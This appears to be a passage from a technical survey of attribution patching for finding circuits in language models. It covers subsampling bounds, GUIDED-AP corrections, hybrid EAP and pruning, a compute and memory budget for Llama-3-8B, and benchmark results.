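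**Hierarchical search** groups blocks into larger blocks, and those into still larger ones. If only one node among N had any effect, a search that splits every block into b parts would find it in about b log_b N runs. Kramár and colleagues used b = 3, the whole number that gives the lowest total. For the 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla, this ideal case would take about 60 runs. Real models have many nodes with some effect, so the search has to follow many branches.

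Both methods can miss nodes through cancellation, because a block whose effects cancel goes to the end of the queue.

**Subsampling.** The program patches a new random subset of nodes in each run, choosing each node with the same small probability p. The estimated effect of a node is the average change in the metric over runs that include it, minus the average over runs that don't. Every run therefore provides information about every node.

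If effects simply add up, the precision of subsampling doesn't depend directly on the number of nodes. In a random subset, the other nodes contribute a variance of p(1 − p) Σ I², where the I are their true effects. Over m runs, a node is in about pm subsets and out of about (1 − p)m. The standard error of its estimated effect is therefore

√(Σ I² / m).

Both p and the number of nodes cancel out, so splitting a site into one copy per position increases the number of runs needed only if it increases the sum of squared effects. Splitting lowers that sum when an effect divides evenly over several positions, and raises it when different positions have large effects of opposite sign.

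The probability p matters because the nodes' effects aren't additive. Kramár and colleagues show that, when nodes interact in pairs, the estimate for a node is off by p times the sum of its interactions with all the others. They used 0.01 and 0.03 because larger values did consistently worse. But on the prompt with 5.2 million neuron nodes, even 0.01 means patching about 52,000 nodes at once, which may change the model's behaviour in ways that no single patch does.

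All three methods worked better than patching nodes one at a time in random order, but worse than attribution patching. They are most useful where gradient estimates are doubtful, such as for whole layers, and where the prompt is too long to patch every layer at every position separately. For an 80-layer model and a 1,024-token prompt, that would take 81,920 runs. With ten important blocks, the block method would need about 1,800.

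For a single prompt pair, Kramár and colleagues recommend blocks because their results are easy to interpret. For a dataset, they recommend subsampling, which can draw a different prompt pair for every run. The other two methods have to repeat the whole search on each pair, so a search that takes 1,800 runs for one pair would take 180,000 for 100 pairs.

Researchers who already have a schema could use its spans as blocks instead of shuffling the nodes. Patching each head and MLP of GPT-2 small over each of nine spans takes 1,404 runs at any prompt length, compared with 159,744 to patch them at each position of a 1,024-token prompt separately.

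### A bound on missed nodes

Subsampling can also give an upper bound on the size of a missed effect. Kramár and colleagues set aside the nodes that AtP\* ranks highest and patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining node, they use Welch's t-test to check whether the data rule out an effect of θ or more. The bound is the smallest θ that the data rule out for every remaining node at the chosen confidence level.

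Setting the top nodes aside makes the test more precise. Suppose one node has an effect of 2, and each of 10,000 others has an effect of 0.01 or −0.01. The squared effects sum to 4 + 1 = 5, so a standard error of 0.02 requires 12,500 runs. Without the large node, the sum is 1, and the same standard error requires 2,500 runs.

The standard error formula also gives a rough estimate of how many runs are needed. For the 5.2 million neuron nodes from before, with squared effects that sum to 1, the largest difference that arises by chance is about 5.6 standard errors, and 99.9% confidence adds another 3.1. Ruling out any missed effect above 0.1 therefore takes about (8.7/0.1)² ≈ 7,500 runs. If each neuron had one score for the whole prompt, there would be 737,280 nodes, the largest chance difference would be about 5.2 standard errors, and the check would take about 6,900 runs.

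In this example, treating positions separately increases the compute needed for the bound by only about 10%, if the sum of squares stays the same, but multiplies the compute needed to patch every node by seven. The bound is therefore an attractive way to look for missed nodes in a per-position search.

Kramár and colleagues set aside the top 1,024 nodes and calculated bounds at 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence. On the single IOI pair, AtP\* had missed a node with a sizeable effect, and the bound settled near that node's true effect fairly early. On a dataset of 120 IOI pairs, AtP\* had not missed any node with a large effect, and the bound kept falling with more runs. The dataset test took far fewer passes than the 122,880 needed to check 1,024 nodes on every pair.

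The test assumes that the measured changes are roughly normally distributed, which Kramár and colleagues found to be mostly true on inspection. They suggest a bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples the runs and is more reliable but slower. On a dataset, the bound applies to a node's average effect, so a node that responds to only one name can still have a large effect on a few prompts.

### Correcting the other estimates

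Exact runs can also improve the scores of unchecked nodes. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observed that on a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. Adding one number to all the unchecked estimates can therefore bring most of them closer to their exact values.

The GUIDED-AP method makes 256 exact measurements in each layer it studies. It first sorts the layer's neurons by the size of their estimated effects, divides them into eight equal groups and picks eight neurons from each group at random. It measures the exact effects of these 64 neurons and calculates the errors of their estimates. It then adds the median error to every unchecked estimate and uses the remaining 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

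The median works better than the mean because a few errors are very large. If five neurons have errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.9, the median is 0.02 and the mean is 0.196. Correcting by the mean would push four of the five estimates far past their true values.

Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDED-AP with a method that runs for the same time but checks only the largest estimates. They tested three models with 9 to 32 billion parameters on IOI, factual completion and subject–verb agreement. GUIDED-AP's average error was 11–26% lower. The random sample was essential to this result. When the correction was instead the median error of the largest estimates, the scores were worse than with no correction in eight of nine settings.

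The improvement is more in the values than in the ranking, since both methods already found nearly all of the ten largest effects. The errors were also small to begin with. In a comparison on 30 IOI prompts in the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-9B, the errors of plain attribution patching added up to 1.5% of the total effect. Checking the largest estimates lowered this to 1.3%, and GUIDED-AP lowered it to 0.95% in 2.7 seconds per layer. A second-order correction of 256 neurons also reached 1.3% but took 18.7 seconds.

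The time GUIDED-AP saves depends on the accuracy a researcher needs. Bringing the error on IOI below 1% by checking the largest estimates took 2,416 exact runs and 16.4 seconds per layer, while GUIDED-AP took 2.1 seconds. On subject–verb agreement, 32 such checks were enough and took a third as long as GUIDED-AP. On factual completion, GUIDED-AP did not get the error below 1%.

A second version learns the typical error of each attention head from 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, then corrects the head's average score on new prompts. It reduced the error of these averages by 75–79% on factual completion, but increased it by 52% on IOI in one of the two models. The 1,600 measurements over-represented heads with large estimates, so the measured errors may not have been typical. Where the correction helped, it took about 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much compute as learning it had used,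 more prompts than most circuit searches use.

Zhang and colleagues treat each neuron or head as one component across all positions. Applying the single-prompt version to per-position scores would require changing how it picks the sample. On the IOI pair, 64% of all copies are at the nine unaffected positions, where the estimate, the exact effect and the error are all zero, so the median error in a sample from all positions would be zero and the method would correct nothing. Sampling only from the last five positions avoids this. If the typical error differs between those positions, each needs its own sample, and five samples of 64 would take 320 exact runs per layer.

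### A slower search after EAP

Exact patching measures one node or edge at a time, so it can underestimate the importance of components that work together. A component can also look unimportant because later layers compensate when it is missing. Finding such components requires a search that changes many edges at once, and EAP can make that search smaller.

*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* combines EAP with edge pruning, the slow mask-training method. The hybrid first removes only the edges with very low EAP scores, then uses the remaining scores as starting values for the mask and trains the mask as usual. The table compares circuits from the three methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, each with about 6% of the edges. Accuracy means agreement with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand.

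| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference of the circuit | Time on one H100 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | 4 seconds |
| Edge pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 2,921 seconds |
| EAP, then edge pruning | 0.759 | 3.42 | 1,579 seconds |

The hybrid took 46% less time than edge pruning alone and lost little quality. It also kept four attention heads that stop later heads from copying the repeated name. EAP alone missed some of these heads when selecting a small circuit, because their individual scores were low. They passed the hybrid's first stage only because its cutoff was loose.

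This result comes from a single task in a small model, and the study did not tune the cutoff. EAP takes only four of the 1,579 seconds, so better gradient estimates in the first stage would add almost no time. They might also allow a stricter cutoff.

The mask has one entry per edge, shared across token positions. On a 14-token prompt, a position-aware graph would need about 500,000 entries instead of 32,491. If EAP removed the lowest-scoring 90%, about 50,000 would remain, roughly 1.5 times as many as in the full graph without positions.

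The same approach works with ACDC as the slower search, a combination that Syed and colleagues also explored. If EAP first reduces the position-aware graph to 2,000 edges, ACDC takes about 2,000 forward passes per prompt pair instead of 500,000. But neither edge pruning nor ACDC can recover an edge that EAP has removed, so the first cutoff should keep many more edges than the final circuit will contain.

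## A worked budget for an eight-billion-parameter model

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and one MLP, and a residual stream of width 4,096. About 7.5 billion of its 8 billion parameters are weights that multiply a vector at every position. Nearly all the rest are in the input embedding table, where the model only looks up values. At two operations per weight, a forward pass takes about 15 billion operations per token, plus the part of attention that grows with the square of the prompt length.

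The budget below is for EAP on 500 prompt pairs at lengths of 16 tokens (typical of IOI), 1,000 tokens, and 8,192 tokens (the model's maximum). All totals are calculated from the model's dimensions, not measured.

### Four kinds of score at three lengths

This budget is for one GPU with 80 GB of memory, processing one prompt pair at a time without computing weight gradients. Weights and activations take 16 bits per number, and scores take 32. For edges, the program stores all source differences (8.7 MB per token) and all target gradients (25.4 MB per token) at full width. For nodes, it stores each head at its own width of 128, and differences and gradients together take about 1 MB per token.

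Every row requires the same 1,500 passes, 1,000 forward and 500 backward. Working memory includes the 16 GB of weights but not the scores, which are averaged over the 500 pairs. The last column lists the largest use of memory after the weights, which is the first to exhaust the available memory as prompts or batches grow.

| Tokens | Scores | Operations (10¹⁵) | Working memory | Score array | Runs out first |
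|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Nodes at every position | 0.36 | 16.1 GB | 68 KB | Saved activations |
| 16 | Position-summed edges | 0.46 | 16.7 GB | 6.4 MB | Target gradients |
| 16 | Per-position edges | 0.46 | 16.7 GB | 102 MB | Target gradients |
| 16 | Per-position and attention edges | 0.46 | 16.7 GB | 104 MB | Target gradients |
| 1,000 | Nodes at every position | 23.6 | 22 GB | 4.2 MB | Saved activations |
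| 1,000 | Position-summed edges | 30.1 | 55 GB | 6.4 MB | Target gradients |
| 1,000 | Per-position edges | 30.1 | 55 GB | 6.4 GB | Target gradients |
| 1,000 | Per-position and attention edges | 30.3 | 55 GB | 12.5 GB | Target gradients |
| 8,192 | Nodes at every position | 255 | 185 GB | 35 MB | Saved attention weights |
| 8,192 | Position-summed edges | 308 | 455 GB | 6.4 MB | Target gradients |
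| 8,192 | Per-position edges | 308 | 455 GB | 52 GB | Target gradients |
| 8,192 | Per-position and attention edges | 326 | 459 GB | 465 GB | Score array |

At 16 tokens, memory limits only the batch size. An 80 GB GPU has room for about 108 pairs at once when scoring edges, and for all 500 when scoring nodes.

At 1,000 tokens every setting still fits, but with edges there is no room for a second pair. Either of two common choices would use up the remaining space. Normalising a separate copy of the residual stream for each query, key and value input requires storing another 25 MB per token, which raises the working memory from 55 GB to just over 80 GB. Running the model in 32 bits makes the differences more accurate but doubles the working memory to 110 GB.

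At 8,192 tokens, even node scoring doesn't fit in memory, because the saved attention weights alone take 137 GB. Gradient checkpointing, scoring in backward hooks and storing each head's output at its own width together reduce the working memory for edge scoring to about 38 GB. For each pair, these methods add one forward pass, plus arithmetic equivalent to up to 2.4 more passes because the head outputs have to be expanded repeatedly.

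After that, only the size of the score array matters. Position-summed edges fit easily, but per-position edges need about 90 GB in total, slightly more than the GPU has. Attention edges make the score array nine times as large, though they add only 6% to the operations if the program uses the shortcut that avoids recalculating each softmax.

A computer with enough main memory could hold the 465 GB there, but the GPU would have to send that much data for every pair. For 500 pairs, this is 232 TB, which takes 2.6 hours to send at 25 GB per second. The arithmetic for the last row takes about 36 minutes at 150 trillion operations per second, roughly half the peak 16-bit speed of an Nvidia A100 GPU. At the same speed, computing the edge scores takes about 3 seconds at 16 tokens and 3.4 minutes at 1,000.

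Llama-3.1-8B has the same dimensions but accepts 131,072 tokens. At that length the full score array would take 106 TB.

Checking whether the scores are stable makes the array larger again, because each resample of the data needs its own set of scores. Nikankin and colleagues resampled their data ten times and found that 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on IOI had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others. Resampling only changes how often each pair counts, so a program can keep ten weighted totals during a single run instead of repeating the passes. For Llama-3-8B, the ten totals take 64 MB for position-summed edges, but 125 GB for the full graph at 1,000 tokens.

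### From coarse to fine at 8,192 tokens

Researchers can avoid the 465 GB array by first finding out which positions and nodes matter. One possible plan has four stages:

1. Score all 1,056 heads and MLPs at every position, using 100 of the 500 pairs.
2. Keep the 50 positions and the 100 nodes with the largest absolute scores. In this example, the nodes are 90 heads and 10 MLPs.
3. Run all 500 pairs and score only the edges among the kept nodes, the embedding and the logits at the kept positions.
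4. Patch the 100 highest-scoring edges exactly on 20 pairs.

The third stage has at most 15,141 edges within each position, or 757,050 across 50 positions. The 90 heads also have 90 × 3 × 1,275 = 344,250 attention edges, since 50 positions form 1,275 pairs. The total is at most about 1.1 million edges, compared with 116 billion in the full graph.

| Stage | Scores | Passes | Operations (10¹⁵) | Score array |
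|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node scores on 100 pairs | 8.7 million | 300 | 51 | 35 MB |
| Edge scores on 500 pairs | 1.1 million | 1,500 | 255 | 4.4 MB |
| Exact patching on 20 pairs | 100 | 2,040 | 323 | – |
| For comparison: the full graph | 116 billion | 1,500 | 326 | 465 GB |

The filter reduces the number of edge scores by a factor of about 105,000. The source differences and target gradients take up 0.16 GB instead of 279 GB because the program stores them only for the kept nodes and positions. With gradient checkpointing, every stage fits on one 80 GB GPU.

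The two gradient stages together take only 6% fewer operations than the full graph, because every pass still processes all 8,192 tokens. If the first stage used all 500 pairs, the two stages would take 56% more operations than the full graph.

Exact patching takes about as much compute as the two gradient stages combined, which brings the total to about 70 minutes. Reusing stored activations can greatly reduce the patching compute for edges late in the prompt. A patch at position 8,000 then takes less than 3% of the compute of a full pass.

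The filter can miss an effect entirely if it is spread over many positions. Suppose a head gathers information from 2,000 tokens and each contributes 0.002 to the metric. Together they contribute 4, but perhaps none of them reaches the top 50, and any 50 of them contribute only 0.1. Summing the node scores within each span of a schema before filtering would reveal such an effect. Spans are also necessary if the prompts don't line up token by token.

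Saturated attention causes a different error. It can leave an important key with a gradient close to zero. PEAP's attention edges can reveal this key in the full graph, but in the plan above, the nodes that feed it may score low in the first stage, and the program then never calculates the edge. Adding the AtP\* correction for queries and keys to the first stage reduces this risk and takes less than two extra forward passes per pair.

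The filter can also discard nodes whose outgoing edges have effects that cancel, and nodes that matter on only a few of the 100 pairs. The final patching stage does not recover any of these. A bound from random subsets of the discarded nodes, as described in the previous section, can show whether the filter removed anything with a large effect.

Benchmark results also suggest keeping the filter loose. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists an average faithfulness gap between Llama 3.1 circuits and the full model of 0.41 for circuits chosen by node scores with integrated gradients, and 0.08 for circuits chosen by plain EAP. Part of the difference arises because the benchmark counts all of a node's outgoing edges toward circuit size when the node is included. Node scores may therefore be better for discarding most of the model than for choosing the final circuit.

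### Shared keys and values

In Llama-3-8B, each group of four heads shares keys and values, an arrangement called *grouped-query attention*. The budget above still gives every head its own key and value edges, as Haklay and colleagues do. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) reports over 1.5 million edges for Llama-3.1-8B, a count that is also consistent with separate edges for every head.

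Treating each shared vector as one target reduces almost everything by half:

| | Separate for each head | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Edges within a position | 1,592,881 | 805,681 |
| Target gradients per token | 25.4 MB | 12.9 MB |
| Dot products, in forward passes | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Full score array at 8,192 tokens | 465 GB | 233 GB |

The last row applies if the program also combines the key links and value links of the four heads. The passes take the same compute either way.

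Effects can cancel out in the smaller graph. The gradient at a shared key is the sum of the gradients from the four heads that use it, so the score of an edge into the key is the sum of four separate scores. If these are 3, −2, 0.5 and −1, the shared score is 0.5, and the researcher can't tell from it that two heads respond strongly in opposite directions. To get separate scores, the program has to give each head its own copy of the key and value before calculating the gradients.

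Separate scores also describe an intervention that isn't directly possible in the original model, because changing a shared key changes it for all four heads. They help identify which head uses the information, while shared scores correspond more closely to changing the model's actual activations.

### Metrics over several answer tokens

The budget assumes that the metric depends on one predicted token. For an answer of n tokens, the program can append the first n − 1 to the prompt and read a prediction at each of the last n positions. The metric adds the results into a single number, so one backward pass is still enough. For a 20-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt, the extra 19 positions add about 2% to the compute.

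Sun calls this *next-token patching* and uses the KL divergence at each answer position, with the correct earlier tokens in place. It measures whether a component matters for each next token, but not how an early mistake changes the rest of the answer. Sun's alternative, *joint-token patching*, compares the probabilities of whole answers. This requires an average over the answers the model might generate, which usually has to be estimated from samples. Each sampled answer needs its own run, although the runs can share the stored activations for the prompt.

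Comparing two answers of several tokens also takes more compute. The first token of each answer depends only on the prompt, but later tokens also depend on the ones before them in that answer, so the model has to process each answer separately. This adds only the second answer's tokens if the prompt is processed once and shared, but otherwise it nearly doubles the number of passes.

Adding up results over answer tokens can also make effects cancel, because a component may help with the first answer token and hurt the second. Scoring each answer token separately takes one backward pass per token. For ten answer tokens, each pair takes two forward and ten backward passes, and keeping all the results at 1,000 prompt tokens raises the full score array from 12.5 GB to about 125 GB.

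de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, used a metric of this kind. They summed log-probabilities over the tokens of the model's answer and compared the result with the same sum for the answer to a problem with plus and minus signs swapped. They kept the compute and memory small by scoring MLP neurons only at the last position of the prompt. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, this gives 458,752 scores at any prompt length.

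They then checked the result with exact patching, replacing the top 1% of neurons together. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the model was more often correct on items where patching restored more of its preference. This supports the selected neurons as a group, but the experiment could not find anything happening at the number positions.

### Reported runs on large models

Published runs show that EAP works on models of this size, but most of these runs merge token positions or score only one. The table lists three papers that report on models with more than a billion parameters.

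| | Largest model | Hardware | Running time | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | Gemma-2-9B | Two 80 GB A100 GPUs | Not given | Merged |
| Seth and colleagues | Phi-2, 2.8 billion parameters (largest with a reported time) | Not given | 86–366 seconds for 256 examples | Merged |
| de Varda and colleagues | 32 billion parameters | Not given | Not given | Last prompt position only |

Sun also ran five-step EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma-2-9B is slightly larger but has less than half as many edges, just over 720,000, because it has fewer heads.

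A real run can take far longer than the time calculated from its operation count. Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on six model families, and their slowest run, IOI in Phi-2, took 366 seconds. With five steps and 16-token prompts, the passes for 256 examples take about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations, or less than two seconds at the speed assumed above. The paper doesn't break down the reported time, but short prompts use a GPU inefficiently, and hooks and data handling add overhead. The 3 seconds calculated for Llama-3-8B at 16 tokens is therefore a lower limit, and a real run could easily take minutes. Long prompts should come closer to the calculated times, because each pass does much more arithmetic for the same overhead.

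The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares circuit methods on shared tasks and four language models, the largest of which is Llama-3.1-8B. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. Entrants submitted one value for each node or edge, and the nodes were whole attention heads and MLPs, so the format did not allow separate scores for each token position.

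Arad and colleagues report exact edge patching results only for GPT-2 small and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5. On Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model, testing every edge this way would take about 42 minutes for one 16-token pair at the speed assumed above, or about 15 days for 500 pairs.

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, searched for complete paths from input to output instead of separate edges. They tested the same two small models on A100 and RTX 4090 GPUs. On IOI, the gap between the circuits' faithfulness and the full model's was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, where random circuits scored 0.72. Brunello and colleagues suggest their search found too few edges in the model with more layers.

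Although the paper by Nikankin and colleagues covers models of up to two billion parameters, the competition results include scores for its integer linear programming method on Llama-3.1-8B. The method matched or nearly matched EAP-IG on IOI and arithmetic, but its gap on multiple-choice questions was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the benchmark gives mixed support for spending compute on better gradients:

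| Task | Gap to full model, EAP | Gap, EAP-IG | Performance score, EAP | Performance score, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 2.08 |
| Arithmetic | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Multiple choice | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

A smaller gap means the circuits behave more like the full model. A higher performance score means the method finds more components that help with the task. EAP-IG had the better performance score on all five tasks, but a smaller gap only on arithmetic. At 8,192 tokens, its five steps would raise the time for the passes from 28 minutes to 1.8 hours. These results give researchers who want to reproduce the full model's behaviour little reason to spend that time, though they come from much shorter prompts and merged positions.

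The PEAP runs described in earlier sections kept token positions separate on Llama-3-8B and, in *Judge Circuits*, on models with up to 27 billion parameters. The Llama-3-8B prompts averaged only about 16 to 21 tokens, close to the shortest case in the budget.
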